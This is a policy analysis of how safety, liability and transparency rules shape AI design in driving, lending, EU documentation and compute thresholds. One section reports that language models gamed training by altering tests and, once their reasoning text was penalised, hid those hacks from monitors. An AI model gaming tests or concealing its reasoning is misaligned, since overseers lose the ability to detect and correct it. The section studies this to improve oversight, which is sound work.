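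None of the three standards bans end-to-end driving, but ISO 26262 gives developers a reason to add a second system. Engineers may split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent components. In one permitted split, the first component meets level D in full and the second needs only ordinary quality management. A developer could use a large learned driver as the second component if the first is a checker that can enforce the requirement alone. Like the safety monitor on a robot arm, the checker must be able to detect the hazard by itself.

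### How a second channel reduces testing

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, makes an economic argument for separate components. One channel in its cars perceives the road with cameras, and another uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate a channel, while a system that merged the sensor data first would need hundreds of millions of hours for each software update.

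Suppose each of two channels makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours on average. If the mistakes are independent, both channels make one in the same hour only once in 100 million hours (10,000 × 10,000). As with aircraft, demonstrating a failure rate takes about three times the average interval between failures in failure-free operation. That is 30,000 hours for each channel, but 300 million hours for a merged system that has to meet the 100-million-hour target by itself.

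The result depends heavily on whether the channels fail independently. Suppose one camera mistake in a hundred coincides with a mistake in the other channel, perhaps because heavy spray affects both. The channels then fail together once in a million hours. Mobileye's *Autonomous Decisions* reports that carmakers want 10 million hours between critical failures before they let drivers look away, so this car would fail ten times too often. Testing alone would take about 30 million hours to prove that shared mistakes are rare enough, so Mobileye has to rely partly on engineering arguments that the channels fail independently.

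The saving comes from running two channels in parallel, not from dividing the work into stages. Three consecutive stages that each failed once in 10,000 hours would together fail about once every 3,300 hours, unless later stages corrected errors from earlier ones. An end-to-end network could also serve as one of two parallel channels. Mobileye itself accepts that a well-engineered system can include a subsystem that skips some of the intermediate stages.

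### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving with largely the same technical content. One of them, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template for countries that include the United States and China. Each country then decides how much of it to put into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. China is already writing mandatory standards that build on the template, Xinhua reports in *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

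The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, will be binding in the countries that apply it, and each will recognise the others' approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent countries formal notice of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier estimate for the new rules, about a month after its publication.

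Under both texts, a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument that the whole vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A company might claim that its taxi is at least as safe at pedestrian crossings as a careful human driver, argue that it has tested every foreseeable kind of crossing, and present results from simulation, test tracks and public roads as evidence. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system and report on how its vehicles perform after release. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

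A safety case reduces the advantage of a modular design because good component tests are not enough to show that the car is safe. The perception module may detect every pedestrian while the planner brakes at the wrong time. The developer of an end-to-end system can use the whole car's behaviour as evidence.

The UN draft's wording is neutral between designs. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, quotes the draft's stated principle of being "performance based and technology neutral", and Sidley found that the draft required no specific technology. The UN could have favoured particular techniques instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, the international motoring federation FIA told a UN working group in 2022 that it preferred narrow AI and supervised learning, a position it called conservative.

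Neutrally worded safety rules can still require more work for one architecture than another. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, recommends testing both overall behaviour and each driving function, including scene understanding and path planning. It also recommends designing AI systems so that people can explain specific decisions. If approval authorities follow this advice when they assess safety cases, developers of end-to-end systems will have to devise tests for functions that their networks do not separate.

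Simulation requirements could also burden end-to-end systems more than modular ones. An end-to-end system needs realistic simulated camera images, whose accuracy is harder to prove than that of the simulated object lists a modular planner can use. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft's requirements for credible simulation were "extremely prescriptive" and even extended to staff qualifications.

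Modular and end-to-end systems face the same restriction on learning. According to a UN document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not learn on the road, and the maker has to validate a retrained model again as a new version. This favours locked models, as in medicine. A modular developer may be able to reuse the evidence for stages it has not changed, but a new perception model can alter what the planner does, so the whole car still needs some retesting.

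### How companies defend their designs

Waymo calls pure end-to-end driving a "black box" and regards an independent validation layer as non-negotiable. The layer checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block any of those paths. But the layer is partly AI, so Waymo cannot verify it as easily as the few lines of arithmetic in a robot arm's monitor.

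In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would also protect its long head start. If a future rule requires a separate validation layer, Waymo's design may have influenced the rule as much as the rule influences later designs.

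Mobileye also has a commercial interest, because it sells systems made of separate components. In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, an essay reposted by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, the company argues that "safety must dictate the software and hardware architecture". Its current design has a primary system, a guardian that checks the primary system's output, and a fallback. One alternative is to brake whenever any sensor triggers it, but Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond* reports that with three sensors this would triple unnecessary braking.

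NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, combines both designs. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes a car that runs an end-to-end AI system alongside a classical driving system. This arrangement fits the split that ISO 26262 permits, but the standard may not be the reason for it, since a second system also protects NVIDIA's customers from crashes and lawsuits.

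Axios names Tesla, the British company Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems. They expect a network trained on enough driving to reason about unfamiliar situations as people do. Waymo has moved partway towards this approach by using fewer, larger models, because it says they make better use of data and computing power. Rules may therefore affect what developers put around a learned driving model more than whether they use one.

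### Where the driver stops being responsible

Engineers classify driving automation by levels. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to act at once. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. At level 4, the car drives itself within its approved area and conditions without needing anyone to take over.

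Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the new UN rules start at level 3. Level 2 systems come under separate, lighter rules and can leave an emergency to the driver. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a level 3 car must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and it must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds.

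Liability changes at the same boundary. A level 2 driver is normally responsible for a crash, though the maker may still be liable for a defect. When the car drives itself, it is harder to blame a person whom the law allowed to look away. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, warned that this could leave a "responsibility gap" in criminal law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the gap by protecting that person from most driving offences while the car drives itself and making an authorised company responsible for how it drives.

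Level 2 and level 3 systems can use much the same software. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that the sensors and computing in its new level 2 system can also support level 3. The main additions would be backup systems for steering, braking and power. A carmaker choosing between the levels is therefore deciding how much hardware to duplicate and how much responsibility to accept, and it can postpone both decisions while keeping its learned driving software.

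### Makers that stayed at level 2

Tesla's letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles are the clearest record of a company explaining its system's automation level to a regulator. California requires a permit to test vehicles at level 3 or above, and permit holders must report how often the system disengages. In late 2020 Tesla's lawyers told the department that its city driving feature was level 2 and would still be level 2 in its final release. They said this was because the feature could not recognise or respond to some hazards, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones.

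The classification also meant Tesla did not have to file the reports, but the letters do not show that this was a motive. Tesla had other reasons to keep drivers responsible, because doing so let it sell the feature to ordinary customers and collect data from their driving.

Tesla's later software showed how much freedom level 2 gives a developer. Tesla announced in its version 12 release notes that one end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. The driver remained responsible, so the change did not bring the system under California's permit rules. A driverless taxi company making the same change would have had to consider whether its permits still covered the vehicle.

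Mercedes's Drive Pilot was the first level 3 system on sale in the United States, but the company left it out of the updated S-Class and offered a level 2 system instead. Mercedes told WardsAuto that certifying a level 3 system state by state was complex, and that it had reassessed what the system was worth to customers.

The second reason is plausible. According to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, the US version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Drivers paid for the hardware plus $2,500 a year. The new level 2 system handles city streets across the country, but the driver has to keep watching.

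In Germany, Mercedes did not face state-by-state approval. An earlier UN regulation has allowed level 3 motorway systems to travel at up to 130 km/h since 2023, but Drive Pilot reached only 95 km/h. S&P Global (2026) reports that the system was still too limited, and that Mercedes was expected to drop it from the updated electric EQS as well. Differing state rules in the US cannot explain this, although the cost of proving safety at higher speeds might.

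Other carmakers mostly gave commercial reasons. BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make level 3 profitable, and BMW is removing its system from the updated 7 Series. Stellantis shelved its level 3 programme in 2025, citing high cost, limited customer interest and the complexity of validation. Some of that complexity comes from regulation, but a careful company would do much of the same testing anyway.

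The withdrawals are therefore moderate evidence that the rules discourage level 3, but weak evidence that the rules are the main obstacle. Mercedes is still developing a faster level 3 system and a level 4 taxi, which suggests that it would accept the duties they impose if the product were more useful.

### How well drivers supervise

Keeping a system at level 2 formally leaves a person in control, but people supervise reliable systems poorly. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), people on a test track supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes before the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking straight at the object. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but did not make them realise in time that they had to act.

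Drivers also learn how to stop the reminders. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, published a month-long study of 14 people using Tesla's Autopilot. The drivers triggered more than 3,800 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles. They usually responded within seconds by nudging the steering wheel, which kept the warnings from escalating but did not prove they were watching the traffic.

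Crash records support the same conclusion. NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes in an investigation of Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA could not count the crashes that drivers prevented, so these figures don't give a failure rate.

A level 2 system that makes fewer mistakes may be safer overall even if its driver catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and its driver catches 95, leaving five. If an improved system makes ten and the driver catches only six, four remain. The tenfold drop in mistakes improves safety only slightly. A regulator who relies on driver supervision therefore needs to measure both how often the system makes mistakes and what share of them the driver catches.

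This also affects how companies develop higher levels of automation. Waymo uses the term "false summit" for the approach of improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone, because some problems can stay hidden while a human supervises and appear only once nobody is there to help. Mercedes, by contrast, intends to use its level 2 system as a step towards levels 3 and 4.

### Safer, or only easier to diagnose?

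No published comparison shows that modular systems have fewer crashes per mile than end-to-end systems in similar conditions. Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, after more than 100 million driverless miles. That is good evidence for the safety of Waymo's whole service, but it doesn't show how much the architecture contributed, because Waymo also uses lidar, detailed maps and selected service areas. Its jointly trained system is also not a traditional modular design. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with Tesla's would not settle the question, because Tesla's supervised system has fewer kinds of sensor and a person behind the wheel.

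There is better evidence that modular systems are easier to diagnose. After an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018, investigators could use the car's records to trace what each part of the software had done. Each time the perception stage reclassified the woman, the prediction stage lost the history of her movement and could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. The separate stages helped investigators find the error, but it arose from how one stage passed information to the next.

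## Do duties to explain and document make AI systems more transparent or less?

Investigators could find the fault in Uber's test car because its software had recorded what each stage did. Some laws require companies to provide similar information even when there has been no crash. US lenders have to give reasons when they refuse a loan, and developers of high-risk AI in the EU will have to describe how their systems work. These duties give companies a reason to choose designs they can explain. They can also lead companies to make an opaque design look transparent, or to avoid learning things they would have to disclose.

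### Reasons for refusing a loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses someone credit must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

The duty requires fairly little explanation. A lender does not have to say how a factor affected the decision, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason, the lender has to name it, even though the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

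A scorecard, the traditional tool of consumer lending, gives points for each factor and adds them up, so the reasons for a decision are easy to read. For example, an applicant might need 100 points and get 70.

| Factor | This applicant | Average for those who barely passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| Share of credit limit used | 18 | 28 | 34 |
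| Length of credit history | 12 | 24 | 25 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 19 | 21 |
| Total | 70 | 101 | 120 |

The CFPB lets lenders compare the applicant with the average for people who barely passed or the average for all applicants. The applicant falls short of the first average by 15 points on late payments, 12 on credit history and 10 on credit use, and of the second by 25 on late payments, 16 on credit use and 13 on credit history. A lender that gave only two reasons would name late payments either way, but the other reason would be credit history under the first comparison and credit use under the second. So even a completely transparent model does not have a single correct list of reasons.

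A complex model has no points to read off, so lenders can instead use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. Lundberg and Lee introduced one widely used method, SHAP, in 2017. It takes the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the facts the model used.

Suppose a model uses only two facts about an applicant, her missed payments and her use of most of her credit limit, and predicts a 21 percent risk of default, compared with an average of 5 percent. SHAP estimates what the model would predict from one fact alone by filling in the other with values from other applicants. Say this gives 9 percent for missed payments alone and 7 percent for credit use alone.

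If SHAP adds missed payments first, they account for 4 percentage points and credit use for the other 12. In the opposite order, credit use accounts for 2 points and missed payments for 14. SHAP averages the two orders, giving 9 points to missed payments and 7 to credit use, which add up to the 16-point difference.

A letter naming both factors would be accurate, but the figures don't show that most of the extra risk comes from the combination of the two. With typical credit use, the applicant's predicted risk would be about 9 percent, a fall of 12 points rather than 7.

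SHAP can also mislead when the values it fills in describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race when scoring real people but not when scoring such artificial cases, so the explanations often pointed to harmless factors. A lender would have to do this on purpose, but the experiment shows that a regulator can't rely on the explanation alone.

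The CFPB's commentary does not mention SHAP. It allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two scorecard comparisons, so a lender with a complex model cannot be sure that SHAP qualifies.

In its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they had to give specific reasons even if complex algorithms made this difficult. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders had to be able to check their accuracy. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents, but described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" in its Federal Register notice (2025).

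The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it remains in force. However, the CFPB announced that it was reducing enforcement, which makes using an unchecked explanation less risky. States and other federal agencies can still bring some cases.

### What bank supervisors expect

Under guidance from 2011, US supervisors also expected banks to document the models they use and have independent experts challenge them. In April 2026, three agencies replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

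The agencies consider complex models inherently riskier and expect more rigorous testing of them, so a bank that follows the guidance will usually have more work to do on a neural network than on a scorecard that does the same job. The guidance also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It would cover a scorecard with statistically estimated points, but probably not a rule that refuses anyone who went bankrupt in the past year.

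This pressure towards simple models is now weak. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Where a bank can't easily evaluate the theory behind a model, they also accept interpretability measures or comparisons with other models, which helps banks that want to use complex models with post-hoc explanations.

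The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information about how banks use such systems. A bank could in theory escape the guidance by replacing its scorecard with a language model. But it would still have to give refused applicants accurate reasons, and a language model's explanation of its decision may not describe what actually caused it.

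### Which models lenders use

In a 2022 study with Stanford researchers, FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology, tested whether explanation tools are good enough for lenders. The team examined products from seven companies and several open-source methods, using credit models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably identified the factors behind a refusal, even for complex models. No tool did best on every test, and the results depended on how people set up the tools and interpreted their output.

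This suggests that a lender can use a complex model and still give accurate reasons if it takes care. Without that care, its letters could look just as specific but name the wrong factors, and applicants would have no way to tell.

Evidence on what lenders use is patchier. FinRegLab found in a 2021 market study that machine learning had made the most progress in credit cards and unsecured personal loans, while many lenders still used logistic regression, the statistical method behind many scorecards. CFPB officials wrote in 2020 that uncertainty about how AI fitted the existing rules might be slowing its adoption, especially for lending decisions. Like EASA's remark about aviation developers turning to knowledge-based AI, this is a regulator's impression of an industry it knows well, with no comparison group.

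Explanation methods are common in Britain, which has different credit laws. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 81 percent of financial firms using AI said they used an explanation method, and 64 percent used SHAP-type methods. Yet 46 percent said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had developed it. The survey covered all uses of AI, not just lending.

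The financial value of a better prediction may explain much of the variation. Suppose a new model would cut a lender's default losses by 5 percent. A lender that loses 4 percent of its $10 billion in loans each year would save $20 million annually, easily enough to pay for validation and explanation tools. At the same loss rate, a lender with $50 million in loans would save $100,000 and might reasonably keep its scorecard.

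### Does a lender need a complex model?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and courts should use models that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, because an explanation that matched it in every case could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the reader may not know which.

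Rudin calls it a myth that complex models predict better when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as age, debts and late payments. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. In a 2018 competition, the scoring company FICO asked researchers to explain a black-box credit model. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model, which they found about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried.

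Other evidence favours complex models. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster and colleagues used data on nearly ten million US mortgages to compare logistic regression with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest predicted defaults somewhat better, and even a modest improvement can be worth a lot to a large lender.

These results are compatible because Rudin compares black boxes with the best interpretable model that specialists can build, while Fuster and colleagues compare a black box with a standard regression. A lender that replaces its old scorecard with a random forest may predict better but lose transparency unnecessarily, since a modern interpretable model might have performed equally well. Rudin acknowledges that such models can take more expertise and computation to build. A vendor can also charge more for a secret formula than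 for a few rules that anyone could copy.

Rudin's argument is weaker for images, sound and free text, where each raw input means little on its own. It therefore applies well to traditional lending but only partly to a lender that wants to analyse the descriptions on bank statements.

The duty to give reasons could push lenders toward interpretable models or away from them, depending on which explanations regulators accept. Regulators tolerate post-hoc methods, so a lender can comply by buying an explanation tool, which costs less than rebuilding its model. If they accepted only reasons read directly from the model, the duty would strongly favour interpretable designs. Applicants get a letter either way, but an outside expert can check the reasons by following the model's own calculation only if they were read directly from the model.

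### What the EU wants to know about architecture

Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, the tests, and the measures for human oversight. The description of the architecture must explain "how software components build on or feed into each other" and fit into the overall processing. Developers give the documentation to authorities on request and do not have to publish it.

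Duties to explain and document AI systems might favour opaque models, because modular systems have more parts to describe. Suppose a company could build a recruitment tool from six components or as a single end-to-end model. For the modular version, the company would describe six components and the connections between them. There are five connections if the components run in sequence, and 15 if each exchanges information with every other. The end-to-end version has one component and no internal connections to describe. If several of the six components are learned models, the company may also have to document several sets of training data.

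Other parts of Annex IV favour the modular design. A developer can describe in one sentence the logic of a component that checks for a nursing licence. It is much harder to explain the logic of a large network and how recruiters should interpret its output. A developer who later replaces one component of a modular system can also reuse most of the descriptions of the others. Engineers normally write down how components connect anyway, because they could not maintain the system otherwise, so the law adds little work there.

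No published evidence shows that modular systems cost more to document. In the closest study, *RAD-AI* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), six software architects rated how well documentation templates covered the requirements of Annex IV. They rated the better of two standard templates at about 36 percent and the researchers' extended version at about 93 percent. These ratings measure whether a template has a place for the required information, not how long it takes to fill in.

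The main gaps were in describing learned components, such as their training data, their error rates and how their behaviour changes after retraining. This suggests that the amount of documentation needed depends more on the number of learned components than on the total number of components. Under the researchers' scheme, the developer marks every boundary between learned and fixed parts and describes the type of output that crosses it, how reliable that output is, how often the model changes, and what happens if it fails. A pipeline with one learned component would need little of this documentation, but a pipeline with five could need more than an end-to-end model.

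Researchers cannot easily answer this question from real documents. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that almost no AI Act documentation for real systems was public, and suggested confidentiality and legal privilege as possible reasons. The cost estimates they cite do not distinguish between architectures. A useful study would record the hours developers spend documenting a modular system and an end-to-end system that do the same job.

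Any difference may not last if AI takes over the paperwork, as O'Keefe and Frazier expect. To get sample documents, Marino and colleagues had a small language model write 120 excerpts describing invented high-risk systems. Legal experts gave the excerpts a median score of 4 out of 5 for realism. This kind of automation would help a developer with six components to describe. But a model that can write convincing documentation for a system that does not exist can also write it for a system its developer barely understands, so inspectors will need to compare the documents with the system itself.

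### The incentive not to know

To explain or document a system properly, a company has to investigate it, and the findings can cost the company money. If a test reveals a fault, the company may be obliged to fix it. If the company is slow to act, the test report may become evidence that it knew about the fault.

Suppose a lender thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its credit model has a serious fault. A test costs $0.1 million and a repair costs $2 million, so testing and repairing any fault found costs 0.1 + 0.3 × 2 = $0.7 million on average. If the lender does not test, a faulty model has a 10 percent chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs $5 million, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 5 = $0.15 million. The lender saves money by not testing, even if the fault would cost its customers $20 million. If 60 percent of faults led to lawsuits, the expected loss would rise to $0.9 million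 and testing would be cheaper.

The best-documented example comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, insurers and technical investigators. After a breach, lawyers often told investigators not to write a formal report or recommend improvements, because a court might make the company hand them over. They had some reason to worry, since in 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to disclose an investigator's report on its 2019 breach. The advice left companies without information that could have helped them prevent another attack.

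In 2025, current and former Meta employees told the US Congress that the company's lawyers had screened, and sometimes blocked, research into harm to children in virtual reality. They said the screening followed leaks of internal research. Meta denied suppressing research.

These cases concern what companies investigate and write down. They do not show that a developer has chosen an opaque architecture to avoid creating evidence. The incentive is plausible, because an end-to-end system produces fewer readable intermediate results that a court could demand. But developers need those results to find their own mistakes, and without them every failure would be harder to diagnose.

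Lawmakers have tried to protect companies that look for problems. US credit rules include a privilege for voluntary self-tests that keeps the results from being used against a lender that corrects any likely violation. The privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as sending people who pose as applicants to a branch. This excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how a lender would normally check a credit model for discrimination. Even a broader privilege would not change the lender's choice in the example above, because the main expense there is the repair.

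Recent changes to the same rules also affect lenders' incentive to test for disparities. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that the rules stopped referring to disparate impact, discrimination in which a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, in July 2026. If courts accept the change, lenders have less to fear from finding such a disparity but also less reason to look for one.

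The US Environmental Protection Agency offers broader protection by reducing penalties for firms that discover a violation themselves, report it promptly and correct it. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Firms that volunteer may already be more conscientious, so the policy might work less well on others.

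A law can instead put developers at a disadvantage for knowing too little about their systems. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products first sold after 9 December 2026, a court can presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. A company that never created the evidence could escape that presumption. But the court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that a defect is likely, so an opaque system could be a disadvantage in court. The AI Act will also require high-risk systems to record events automatically, which limits developers' freedom to avoid keeping logs.

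### When developers train the reasoning text

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, or use other AI models to check it, to catch misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by taking a shortcut. A model told to fix a program might instead alter the tests so that the faulty program passes.

A model's reasoning text is useful only if it still reflects what the model is doing. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training accident that weakened this connection. A penalty for shortcuts had been applied to the reasoning text, so the model could reduce the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut as well as by not taking it.

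Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), taken from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning text, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Exposing the reasoning to the penalty is therefore the likely cause of the drop in mentions, though a single comparison of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

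If signs of hacking are a fair measure of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks mentioned in the model's reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning text would have seen a slight improvement, and someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large one, even though the model was hacking more.

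The law didn't cause this accident, but a badly written rule could create the same pressure. Suppose a regulator fined developers whenever a model's reasoning text mentioned a shortcut. The cheapest response might be to train the model until its reasoning text looked clean. A developer could get the same result without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by discarding every trial model whose reasoning looked alarming. A company that expected courts to read the text would have a similar motive, and might even prefer a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of readable text.

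A regulator can avoid much of this by judging what the model does, such as whether it altered the tests, and treating the reasoning text as a clue. It could also require developers not to penalize that text during training. Commentators had urged this before Google's report. The blogger thezvi drew this lesson in *The Most Forbidden Technique* from OpenAI experiments in which models under enough training pressure learned to hide their intentions.

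Developers sometimes fail to keep the two apart. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a 2026 post, describes an error that exposed the reasoning text to the reward signal in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Commenters disagreed about whether this had any effect. Some thought the reward in those episodes depended only on whether the model completed its task, in which case the text would not have mattered. The post criticised Anthropic's procedures but thanked the company for reporting the error, which outsiders would otherwise have struggled to discover.

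The post also proposes a check that doesn't require judging the content of the reasoning. An inspector changes the reasoning text in a sample of training episodes, leaves everything else the same, and sees whether the reward changes. If an error affects 8 percent of episodes and the check detects it in every affected episode it examines, a random sample of 100 would miss the error about once in 4,000 times. A sample of that size would almost certainly have missed an earlier error at Anthropic, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000.

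## Do training-compute thresholds change which models are built?

Laws on the most capable general-purpose models often impose extra duties once a developer uses more than a certain amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A developer close to the threshold can stay below it by training slightly less. There is little evidence so far that developers have done this, and the price of computing usually gives them a stronger reason to economise than the law does.

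### How to estimate training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge quantity of text. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter. Two of them go into making the prediction, and four into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

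Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model from 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters, on 3.3 trillion tokens. An estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives a total of about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and training it on 17 trillion takes 1.02 × 10²⁵. The model would cross the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ operations at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

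The formula covers only pretraining, the main training run. Developers usually train a model further, for instance by reinforcement learning, and both the EU and California count that compute toward their thresholds too.

A model's architecture affects how much compute its training takes. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and only the parameters in use count. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time needs about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 40 billion. It can therefore stay under a compute threshold more easily than an ordinary model of the same total size. But the design also reduces the developer's computing bill in proportion to the compute saved, so developers have good reason to choose it even without a rule.

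### What changes at each line

| Training compute | Where | What changes above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU (indicative) | A model that can generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. Its developer must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| 10²⁵ | EU | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
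| One third of the original model's compute | EU | A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model |
| 10²⁶ | California | The developer must publish a transparency report, and a safety framework too if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |

The 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. It is only indicative. A model that can do nothing but transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used ten times that much compute to train it. The EU rules therefore favour narrow models at any size.

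Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer that crosses this threshold, or knows that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable, so staying below is a less certain way to avoid the classification.

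The guidelines also include the one-third rule. A company that adapted Phi-3-mini to medical questions by training it on another 10 billion tokens would use about 0.3 percent of the original compute. It would need 1.1 trillion tokens to reach one third. Most companies will never come close, since adapting a model this way typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The rule gives a small company one more reason to adapt an existing model instead of training its own, but the cost of training was already a much larger reason.

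California sets its compute threshold in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). The definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* combine the compute used for the original training and for any later changes. But a company becomes a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. The law therefore does not seem to cover a small firm that adapts another company's frontier model.

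According to a legislative analysis by the California State Assembly, developers that cross the state's compute threshold only have to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, not meet any particular safety standard. Catastrophic risks are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers below the revenue limit can publish a less detailed report.

The United States also briefly had a national threshold. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, so these narrow models faced a stricter reporting rule than general-purpose ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

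### Who gains by staying below a line

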